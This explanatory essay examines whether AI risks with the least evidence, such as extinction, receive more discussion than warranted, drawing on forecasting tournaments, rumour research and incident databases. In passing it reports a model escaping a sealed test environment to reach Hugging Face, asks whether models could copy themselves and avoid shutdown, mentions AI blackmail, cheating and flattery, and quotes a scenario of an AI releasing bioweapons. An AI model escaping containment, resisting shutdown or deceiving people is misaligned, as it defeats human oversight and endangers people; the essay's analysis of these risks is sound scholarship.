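# Do the AI risks with the least evidence get the most discussion?

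## What exactly is being claimed?

The debate over AI risk covers every way AI might hurt people, from fraud and faked videos to human extinction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces the concern about extinction to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself better than engineers could, and that each version would then build a better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

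In September 2026, this argument among specialists reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, reported that the post had over 150 million views two days later. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had not known that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds.

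Critics answered within the week. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of the technology. Lennard found the timing suspicious because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had joined the warnings just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

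Writing in The New World, the science writer Ball (2026) complained in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that claims of doom, like claims of utopia, will always draw more clicks than accounts of AI as a useful tool that also churns out junk. He wrote that Hubinger's figure seemed "plucked out of thin air". Three weeks later, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect), he added that the industry had set the terms of the debate and that journalists had scarcely asked where the extinction claims came from.

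Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger, replied for the other side in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointing out that AI researchers with no company ties are just as worried. Over half of 1,580 researchers in a 2024 survey, most of them academics, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human power. Company leaders had also voiced the fear before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating it in 2013. This is a good answer to an accusation of bad faith, but it does not address the complaint about evidence, because honest people can share a belief that few observations support. Ball had already granted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said.

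### Three claims inside one charge

The critics make three claims. The *descriptive claim* is that the AI risks with the least evidence get more discussion than their evidence warrants. The *causal claim*, or *scarcity claim*, is that the lack of evidence produces the discussion, because a story that can't be checked against facts is easy to tell and arguments about it are hard to settle. The *evaluative claim* is that this excess discussion does harm by distorting what the public, researchers and legislators treat as urgent.

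Hardly anyone states all three claims explicitly. El Louadi, who makes the charge in an academic paper, argues that speculative risks "dominate discourse without empirical warrant" and that this misdirects policy attention and funding. Those are the descriptive and evaluative claims, though he doesn't count how much discussion each risk gets. He blames the imbalance on ideology and an investment bubble, while Lennard stresses how well talk of speculative risks suits executives.

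The scarcity claim is more often implied than argued. Ball comes closest to arguing it. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to a recent hacking episode involving an OpenAI model. Ball objected that he could have improvised that story with no inside knowledge.

Suppose a newspaper prints thirty articles in one month on extinction by AI and ten on AI-assisted fraud, although the police have thousands of records of the fraud and there are no records of AI causing extinction. The descriptive claim is true of this newspaper, but the other two claims may be false. If the editor runs the extinction articles because readers fear death, and would run sixty if there were proof of the risk, the scarcity claim is false. If she runs them because columnists can write them quickly, with no records to consult and no officials to call, the scarcity claim is true. The evaluative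 claim could still be false, for example if the extinction articles replaced celebrity news and the fraud reporters have as much space as before.

### Scenarios, harms and attention

All three claims compare one risk with another, so it matters what counts as a risk. A *risk scenario* is a description of how AI could cause harm, including who or what causes it, by what steps, and to whom. "AI could kill us all" is not a scenario because it leaves out the steps. The ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes them. Pinker's sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens by quoting it. An AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories, finds the remaining humans in its way, and in mid-2030 releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities. Drones hunt down the survivors.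 Spelling out the steps lets a reader dispute each one, but the detail is not evidence that any of them will happen.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, shows what goes missing when nobody spells the steps out. He borrows a standard formula from risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what it threatens (the exposure), times how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. In discussions of extinction, the exposure is enormous: every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. But Benthall complains that the hazard is just "AI", which is too vague to have a probability. Without a definite hazard, multiplying by even a huge exposure gives a result that means very little.

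A *documented harm* is harm from AI that has happened and that somebody has recorded. Ball's examples include fraud, the generation of child sexual abuse images and violation of artists' copyright. El Louadi lists worker displacement as an observable risk and gives its current impact as more than 300 million jobs "at risk", but that figure is a forecast, and only jobs already lost to AI would count as documented harm.

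A *thinly evidenced risk*, at the other end, is supported mainly by argument, forecast or analogy, with few or no direct observations. The label describes the support for a risk, not how likely it is.

Critics mostly target *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Benthall reasonably asks what could be "similarly bad" to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a usable answer with three separate endpoints: the death of the species, a permanent loss of civilization, and an irreversible loss of human power over events. Severe disruption alone is none of these. For example, a month without electricity across a continent would be a catastrophe, but people would rebuild.

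*Loss of control* is a narrower idea that people often confuse with extinction. It means a scenario in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot reliably correct or stop them. In the OpenAI episode, a model escaped a test environment that was meant to be sealed and gained access to Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and data. News reports said that the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, responded that the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have shut the model down at any time had they been watching. On those facts, the episode meets the first part of the definition but not the second. It is still an observed event, and it bears far more directly on loss of control than on extinction.

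*Attention*, finally, is the measured share of discussion that a risk receives in a stated place, such as news articles, research papers, laws or web searches. To turn the 150 million views of Coxon's post into a share, someone would have to count the views of posts about fraud or data centers over the same days. Attention also does not mean agreement. Lennard and Ball deplore the amount of discussion about extinction, but a keyword search would include their own articles in that amount.

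### What "little evidence" can mean

People say that there is little evidence for a risk in three quite different situations. Perhaps nobody has looked. Perhaps people have looked and found nothing. Or perhaps the event is of a kind that can happen only once, so that no record of earlier cases could exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows why the difference matters:

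new odds = old odds × (chance of finding nothing if the risk is real ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is not)

Suppose someone starts at even odds that a risk is real, and that a search never finds signs of a risk that isn't real. If the search had an 80% chance of finding a sign of a real risk, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.2 and lowers the probability from 50% to about 17%. If it had only a 5% chance, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.95 and lowers the probability to about 49%.

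If nobody has looked for evidence of a harm, the multiplier is exactly 1, so the lack of evidence shouldn't change our estimate of how likely the harm is. For example, a welfare office that keeps no record of its software's mistakes has no evidence of wrongful refusals, however many there are. The sensible response is to start keeping records.

El Louadi argues that people should lower their estimate of near-term catastrophe because, sixty years after Good, nobody has seen a machine improve itself in a sustained, open-ended way. He writes that experiments aimed at this produced modest gains over a cycle or two and then levelled off. The form of the argument is sound, and this kind of missing evidence helps critics most. The argument's strength depends on how likely anyone was to see such self-improvement. For most of those sixty years no computer could write a useful program on request, let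 alone a better version of itself, so nearly all the relevant evidence comes from the last few years. His review also stops in November 2025, so it is weaker evidence about this year's systems than about last year's.

Human extinction can happen only once. Survivors will always count zero past extinctions of their own species, whether the danger was large or small, so they can learn almost nothing about its size from that count. A documented case could never arrive in time to be a reasonable condition for taking the risk seriously. Claims about extinction still need support, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates observed mechanisms, justified extrapolations and speculative transitions, and argues that evidence for a mechanism is not evidence that the mechanism can lead to an existential catastrophe. Engineers can watch a model get out of a test environment and study how a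 failure spreads from one network to the next. The step from there to the end of humanity remains an inference, and people who believe in it need to explain which barriers would have to fail along the way.

### What would count for and against each claim

To test the descriptive claim, researchers should make two independent rankings of the same risks, one by strength of evidence and one by how much attention they get. The claim gains support if risks with little evidence consistently rank near the top for attention. It fails if documented harms rank there instead, or if the two rankings are unrelated.

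The answer may well depend on who is discussing AI, so a critic who says that extinction dominates "the debate" needs to specify which debate. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by US state committees on AI with research papers on human-computer interaction and related subjects. Of the papers, 48% discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones. None of the committee reports did, although 44% of them covered misinformation, close to the 46% of papers that did. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that journalists were more concerned than researchers with tangible harms to society.

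The evaluative claim depends partly on facts. The distraction argument is stronger if money, coverage or legislation for documented harms shrinks as talk of extinction grows, and weaker if both grow together. Critics also allege harms other than distraction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a decade of talk of extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors treat warnings about AI's power as advertisements for it. That could be true even if documented harms lost no coverage.

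The rest of the evaluative claim is a judgment about what should determine how much attention a risk gets. Someone who thinks attention should depend on the size of the possible loss, the E in Benthall's formula, can fully accept the descriptive claim and still want more discussion of extinction.

The scarcity claim is the hardest of the three to test. It would gain support if people discussed a scenario less once solid data arrived, or if they discussed it more than an equally frightening scenario about which more facts were known. Discussion that grew as evidence came in would count against the claim. There are hints of such growth in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, where Futrelle (2026) treats the recent run of reports about AI's destructive power as the reason to be afraid.

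A lack of evidence also cannot alone explain why interest rose suddenly. Ball remarks that Coxon said nothing that Bostrom and others had not said years before, and evidence of extinction risk was no more plentiful in 2014 than in 2026. Fortune (2026) places the post in the context of a shift in American opinion on data centers that pollsters had detected that February and March. Severity complicates the comparison too, because the worst outcomes have the fewest past cases. Fear of those outcomes could produce the whole pattern even if the lack of evidence had no effect.

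Nobody appears to have tested the scarcity claim directly for AI. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 study that breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, touches on it. The study includes a critic's complaint that believers in AI doom make up a mechanism without evidence when someone asks them for one. This complaint is the scarcity claim's premise. Testing whether such freedom to invent leads people to talk more about extinction than they otherwise would requires measuring attention.

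## Why might a lack of evidence produce more discussion?

People usually write about a subject because something happened or somebody found something out. If the scarcity claim is true, a lack of evidence must also lead to discussion somehow, and writers in several fields have suggested ways this could happen. Missing facts might make stories easier to produce, keep arguments from ending, make people anxious enough to talk, or leave room for claims surprising enough to repeat. Some of these ideas have evidence behind them, though little of it concerns AI, and there are also good reasons to expect a lack of evidence to reduce discussion.

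### Few facts rule out few stories

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute, in *Not Even Wrong*, contrasts his figure with P(doom), AI researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. Anyone could check Graunt's figure against the same records, and a rival who thought the true figure was 10 in 100 would have had to explain why the records listed so many more deaths. There are no comparable records for checking an estimate of P(doom), whether it is 2% or 90%.

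*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) examines how people argue when evidence is scarce. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Ethicists were debating what to do if it let people live forever or connect their brains to machines. Nordmann noticed that their arguments began with an "if" about a merely possible technology and ended with a "then" about what needed attention now, as though the technology were certain to arrive.

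His clearest example is immortality. If doctors could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality is complicit in murder, although nothing in the argument makes the treatment more likely.

Nordmann compares this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if present warming trends continue. People who heard that warning asked whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them. Those questions concern present conditions, which scientists can investigate, but people who make "if and then" arguments skip such questions. Nordmann also distinguishes what the laws of nature permit from what people can build. The laws of nature permit a great deal, so they rule out few stories. Knowledge of what people can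 build, such as costs and failure rates, would rule out far more, but very little of it exists for technologies that don't exist yet.

This explains how a future with little evidence behind it can come to seem urgent, but it doesn't show that people discuss such a future more than a well-evidenced one. Nordmann chose his examples to illustrate a fault in reasoning and did not measure how much discussion any topic received. One of his observations points the other way. Some ethicists had been waiting for a genuine nanotechnology problem, and they began a new debate about managing risk once they had a concrete question to examine, which was whether nanoparticles are toxic.

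The philosopher Armin Grunwald later answered that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies even when facts are missing, as long as people make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on. He treats such speculation as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics, because it cannot tell anyone what to do about an actual problem.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for similar habits in academic writing about AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large scholarly databases, and found 233 publications that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They removed 45 duplicates, kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts, and kept 81 of those after reading them in full. At least two of the three researchers read each paper in the final sample.

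These papers very often calculated probabilities and dates, but almost none discussed the chips, investment or politics that any real AI system depends on. Many authors treated machine consciousness as a milestone without showing how a machine might reach it. Their conclusions also differed widely. One author argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while two others suggested in a joint paper that advances in systems built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Both papers were indexed and peer-reviewed. Bareis and colleagues quote two critics from the sample, Johnson and Verdicchio, who wrote that the absence of real understanding gives futurists "a free hand to present misleading and sometimes contradictory scenarios".

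That quotation comes close to stating the scarcity claim's premise. The review gives some support to that premise, but much less to the conclusion that freedom to speculate leads to more discussion. Bareis and colleagues report most of their findings as "many papers" or "almost no contribution" rather than as counts. They also had no comparison group, and papers on biased hiring software might be just as careless about chips and investment. Bareis and colleagues concede that critics of existential risk seem to publish outside the two databases, so the field may look more uniform in their sample than it is. A search for "rogue AI" also favours speculative work over technical studies of how current models misbehave. They attribute the amount of attention the subject attracts mainly to the drama of the story and the interests of technology companies.

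### Disputes that nobody can win

People might keep retelling an easy story because the argument about it never ends. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is not a very satisfactory method when the forecast is that everyone will die. He adds that many forecasts are really small talk or bids for attention. A forecast can serve those purposes without coming true, so a forecaster who only wants conversation doesn't need it to be checkable.

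In 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and had incentives to persuade each other. Karger et al. (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that opinions had hardly converged after months of debate and millions of words. The widest disagreement was over AI.

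*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Perfectly rational people examining the same elusive evidence should have moved towards each other's views, but people who look for support for what they already believe might not, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the distant future. This is some of the best evidence that opinions drift when nobody can check them, although it concerns only the worried side.

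The same team then ran a smaller, more intensive version, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). In the spring of 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, debating online and holding video calls. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three gave a reason from outside the debate: politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

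Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The worried group gave more weight to arguments with many logical steps.

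One result counts against the idea that a lack of feedback sustains disagreement. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and included severe misery and large falls in population as well as extinction, the two groups' forecasts were much closer. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. If a lack of feedback were enough to sustain disagreement, they should have disagreed most here, since none of them will live to see this forecast scored either. Part of their disagreement must come from how fast each side expects the world to change.

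Of the original tournament's 172 questions, 38 have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. On four tests of progress, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy also had no clear connection with how worried a person was about the long run. These first results therefore gave neither side much reason to concede.

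Opinions do change on questions where new facts keep emerging. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

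The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) then reported forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. These panels had different members and questions from the 2022 tournament, so the forecasters who disagreed then may still disagree. Still, superforecasters as a group are clearly willing to expect serious harm from AI.

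Estimates of the worst outcomes still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades with its expert panel's estimate of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The panel's estimate is lower even though its definition of a catastrophe, which requires the deaths of only a tenth of the world's population, is easier to meet than extinction.

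The tournaments measured belief, but the scarcity claim is about how much people discuss a risk. The participants wrote millions of words, but the organizers had recruited them to argue. In other settings, people who can't convince each other may move on to another topic.

### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Some critics go further and say that no observation could settle the dispute, because one side has arranged its case to fit any observation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods give AI systems motives very unlike human ones, and that once such systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those motives. Barnett and his co-authors have a stake in the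 dispute, since they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make predictions about weaker systems that people can study now, and they find none in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. When a chatbot behaves kindly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its training taught it to sound kind, whatever its real goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies fit both a poisoning plot and ordinary generosity, but nobody takes the plot seriously without specific evidence for it.

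Barnett and colleagues weaken their essay by also arguing that the evidence contradicts the book. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models, but Barnett and colleagues find these more human than alien and add that models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If those observations count against the theory, then the theory does predict something. Barnett and colleagues could answer, and come close to saying, that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their claims whenever new evidence arrives. But that is a criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares argue, and it doesn't show that evidence couldn't test the theory.

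A claim can also make a definite prediction and still be hard to test. "A superintelligent AI built with today's methods would kill everyone" is one example, because nobody should want to run the test and nobody would be left to report a bad result. The optimists' claims are hard to test too. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep AI safe by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults, as engineers did with cars and planes. But that record comes from systems that people can control, and they may not be able to control future AI. It is reasonable to distrust great confidence about anything so hard to check. This part of the criticism applies strongly to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it doesn't refute someone who puts the risk at 5%.

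A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Barnett and colleagues' insistence that only empirical evidence should count. The objection has some merit, since engineers often reject bridge designs on theoretical grounds. But they can do so because other bridges have tested the theory, and Barnett and colleagues say that kind of support is missing.

The best reply is that people who fear AI have made testable predictions. In the 2023 collaboration, the worried participants agreed that they would be less worried if the answer to the METR question was no. To show how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a participant whose estimate of the risk starts at 25%. There is a 20% chance that the chosen question gets a reassuring answer, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. Someone whose estimate can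 fall by three quarters doesn't hold an unfalsifiable belief. Experiments have since confirmed some of the older predictions about how models would behave.

So the charge applies mainly to the last step of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares believe there is a sharp line between AI too weak to kill us and AI strong enough to succeed, and that nothing learned before the line guarantees safety after it. Observations of today's models can provide evidence about the motives and abilities that lead up to that line, but much less about what happens beyond it. An argument could therefore make progress on the early steps without resolving the final one.

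Barnett and colleagues also provide a small example of how a lack of evidence can lead to more discussion. They reply to the book at length, even though they complain that its lack of clear premises makes a reply "inherently difficult".

### Ambiguity, anxiety and rumour

Psychologists have studied talk about uncertain events since the Second World War, when rumours worried governments. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed a simple law:

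R ≈ i × a

In Allport and Postman's formula, the amount of rumour varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned times the ambiguity of the evidence about it, so there is no rumour if either is zero. Their example was the price of camels in Afghanistan. Most Americans didn't know the price, but they didn't spread rumours about it because they didn't care.

The formula makes the scarcity claim precise. If two risks are equally important, people should talk more about the one with the more ambiguous evidence. The formula also expresses the problem of severity, because *i* is so large for extinction that even a small *a* could produce a lot of talk.

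Allport and Postman called their formula a basic law, but they had adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, not derived it from measurements of rumours. An early field experiment by Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick (1955) gave the general idea some support. They arranged for the principal of a girls' school to take pupils out of class without explanation, and planted a rumour about stolen examination papers. The rumour spread widely through the school.

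Later research weakened the case for the formula. The social psychologist Ralph Rosnow reviewed the studies in *Inside Rumor* (1991) and found that anxiety was more strongly linked to spreading rumours than uncertainty was. Importance had also proved hard to measure. Rosnow revised the theory, proposing that people pass on rumours to cope with anxiety as well as uncertainty.

That revision matters for AI because evidence can reduce uncertainty while increasing anxiety. The public learned more about what AI models can do from the Hugging Face episode, for example. Under Allport and Postman's formula, less ambiguity should have meant less talk, but under Rosnow's account, frightening news could easily have produced more. Rumour is also an imperfect model for scholarly debate, because a philosopher may be happy to work on an open question for thirty years, whereas a pupil who repeats gossip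 about stolen papers wants to know what happened that morning.

### Surprising claims travel

The sociologist Murray Davis suggested another way for weak claims to attract discussion. In *That's Interesting!* (1971), he argued that theorists become famous because their theories are interesting, not because the theories are true. According to Davis, an interesting theory denies something that its audience takes for granted but believes fairly loosely. People call a theory obvious if it confirms what they already believe, and absurd if it denies something they are sure of.

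Evidence could fit into Davis's account by making assumptions harder to deny. A writer who claimed that phone fraud is rare would not be believed, because the police have too many records of it. People have had less reason to examine the assumption that machines remain tools, so a writer can still surprise them by denying it. Davis classified interesting claims but did not test whether they spread further than others. His theory also implies that surprise depends on the audience. The argument that AI could cause human extinction startled the public in September 2026, though specialists had known it for decades.

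Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy came closer to a test in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021). They used three large projects that had repeated published experiments, mostly in psychology and economics, to check whether they gave the same results. Papers that failed this check had on average about 153 more citations than papers that passed. The gap didn't shrink after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations of failed findings acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting.

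The gap was widest for papers from *Nature* and *Science*, but the project that checked those journals had repeated only 21 studies. Eight failed, and a few famous papers can greatly change an average over so few. A much larger study by Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi (2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely more than 14,000 psychology papers were to replicate. It found no relationship between that likelihood and citations, but papers that received more media coverage were more likely to fail. Together, the two studies are weak evidence that scholars prefer unreliable claims and somewhat better evidence that journalists do.

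These studies suggest that findings can attract more interest than their reliability warrants, but they can't show whether having no observations produces more interest than having a few. Every paper in them reported data, though some of the data misled people. A psychologist who reports that a brief exercise improves exam results gives others a number to check, but nobody has reported an experiment on human extinction.

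### Facts start conversations too

Evidence can also increase discussion. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) that an event is more likely to become news if it fits the rhythm of publication. A bank robbery happens in an afternoon and can be in the next day's paper, but a harm that has not happened gives reporters no event to cover. Documented harms involve victims, court dates and official figures, each of which can prompt a new article.

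AI has not caused an extinction that journalists could report, so news about the risk depends on public statements such as Coxon's post and the 2023 statement. Coverage can surge after one statement and then fall to very little until the next.

Research has a similar bias towards facts, which scholars call the *streetlight effect*. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys elsewhere but searches for them under a street lamp because the light is better. A researcher studying errors in face recognition can run the software on photographs and count the mistakes within weeks, while one studying extinction has nothing comparable to count. If careers depend on publishing results, many researchers will choose subjects like face recognition.

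Johannes Hoelzemann, Gustavo Manso and colleagues tested the general effect in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2022). Participants in an online experiment searched among projects whose value they didn't know. Some received accurate data about one project. When that project was attractive but not the best, the data made participants 54% less likely to discover the best one, because they stopped looking too early.

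For AI, this effect should draw researchers away from risks with little evidence. But researchers can produce data on those risks by surveying people. Nobody can measure the probability of extinction, so a survey might ask 1,000 people to estimate it and publish the median. That number has a sample size and a date, and journalists can report it and other researchers can compare it with other estimates. Harford doubts that the ritual exchange of such numbers is a good way to start serious conversations. It does make an unobserved risk look like a measured one, and Bareis and colleagues make much the same complaint about the calculations in their 81 papers.

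### A toy model of the two effects

Simple arithmetic shows how these forces might combine. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose that an open dispute produces 10 contributions a month, such as articles or papers, and that there is a fixed chance *p* each month that somebody settles it. The dispute then lasts 1/*p* months on average, so:

expected contributions = 10 ÷ *p*

Suppose people are equally interested in two disputes, and each draws 10 contributions a month while it is open. One concerns a well-documented harm and has a 20% chance of being settled each month, so on average it lasts five months and produces 50 contributions. The other concerns a risk with little evidence and has a 1% chance, so on average it lasts 100 months and produces 1,000. The second dispute produces twenty times as much discussion only because it takes longer to settle, which is the scarcity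 claim in its purest form.

But documented harms keep happening. Suppose that after the first dispute is settled, each quiet month brings some chance of a fresh incident that reopens discussion the following month. A new fraud might use a different method, for example, and people would argue again about who should have prevented it. Over ten years the expected totals are:

| Chance of a fresh incident in a quiet month | Documented harm | Thinly evidenced risk |
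|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 701 |
| 5% | 272 | 701 |
| 27% | about 700 | 701 |
| 50% | 861 | 701 |

The figure for the thinly evidenced risk is below 1,000 because some of its discussion would happen after the ten years end. With no new incidents, the thinly evidenced risk gets about 14 times as much discussion as the documented harm. The two get equal discussion at a 27% chance of an incident. Above that, the documented harm gets more, even though people settle each dispute about it as quickly as before. Which one gets more discussion therefore depends on how often incidents happen, and that can't be worked out from the rules for settling disputes.

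Boredom also narrows the gap. If there are no fresh incidents but people have a 5% chance each month of dropping either subject, settled or not, the documented harm produces about 42 contributions in total and the thinly evidenced risk about 168. The ratio falls from 20 to 4. Something like this seems to have happened to the most extravagant predictions about nanotechnology, which few people still argue about although nobody showed they were impossible.

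The model also treats the two subjects as separate, but they often overlap. A single event can renew discussion of both. After the Hugging Face episode, security specialists had a real intrusion to examine, and Coxon had an example for his warnings about extinction.

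## How strong is the evidence for each kind of AI risk?

In the toy model, every risk was either documented or thinly evidenced. El Louadi divides AI risks in much the same way in his table, with job displacement, biased output and concentrated power as "observable" and misaligned superintelligence and self-improving machines as "speculative". Two categories are too few. For example, it's hard to say where biological weapons, which his table leaves out, would belong. Scientists have run a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with the relevant laboratory work, which is more than speculation, but nobody has recorded an AI-assisted attack.

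A five-step scale works better, ranked from strongest evidence to weakest: harm counted across a population, individual recorded incidents, controlled experiments on people or AI models, expert forecasts, and argument alone.

### What each step can show

Criminals could use AI to copy a young man's voice, then phone his parents and beg for money. We can conclude from *argument alone* that criminals will probably try this, because cloned voices are cheap and parents trust their children's voices. The police then know what to look for, but not how often it will happen, because criminals may have easier ways to steal.

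An *expert forecast* expresses an argument as a number. If fifty fraud specialists estimate how many such calls people will receive next year, somebody can later compare their estimates with what happened. The estimates deserve trust if the specialists have forecast similar questions accurately before. If nobody has ever found out the answer to a similar question, the forecast adds little to the specialists' existing arguments.

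In a *controlled experiment*, researchers might play a cloned voice to 150 volunteers and a stranger's voice to another 150, choosing at random who hears which. If many more people in the first group agree to send money, the clone is almost certainly the reason. No other step identifies causes as well. But the volunteers may suspect a test, and the researchers have done the work that a criminal would otherwise have to do. Similarly, experiments on AI models show what a model does in a situation somebody built for it, but not how often that situation comes up.

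A *recorded incident* is a case from ordinary life, such as a retired teacher who wired £4,000 after hearing an AI-cloned voice she took for her son's. A single well-attested case is enough to establish that this harm happens, but even many cases don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many such calls were made or how many victims didn't report them.

Measuring the rate of harm requires counting it across a population, for example by asking 50,000 randomly chosen households what they lost to fraud last year. Such a survey shows how big the problem is and whether it is growing. It is often weak evidence about causes, since many victims can't tell a cloned voice from a good human mimic.

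The scale ranks how directly people have observed a harm, not how likely or severe it is. A risk can also be on a high step because careful researchers looked for the harm and found none.

### How people build incident databases

Most knowledge of AI incidents comes from a few databases, and nearly all of them depend on the press. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, mainly news articles, and its editors review them and group those about the same event. AIAAIC works in a similar way. The OECD's monitor uses software to gather and summarize news stories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and severity. This makes the cases easier to compare but adds no new ones, so a fraud that appears in both the tracker and the database is still a single observation.

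In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the process in detail for their own dataset. They began with hundreds of millions of news items, including 674 million articles from a single archive. Software kept the texts whose main keywords matched a list of more than 100 AI terms. A language model then judged whether each text described an AI risk and, if so, whether it described an event. To count as describing an event, a report needed an identifiable actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a time or a place. Commentary and policy analysis usually failed this test, so the researchers set them aside. Finally, software compared the remaining reports in pairs to identify those covering the same event.

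The event test is sensible because nobody could match two reports without a name or a date. But if a company's software marked down older job applicants for six years, the harm would have no single date, and the applicants might not know that software was involved. There would be no event for a reporter to write about or a database to record.

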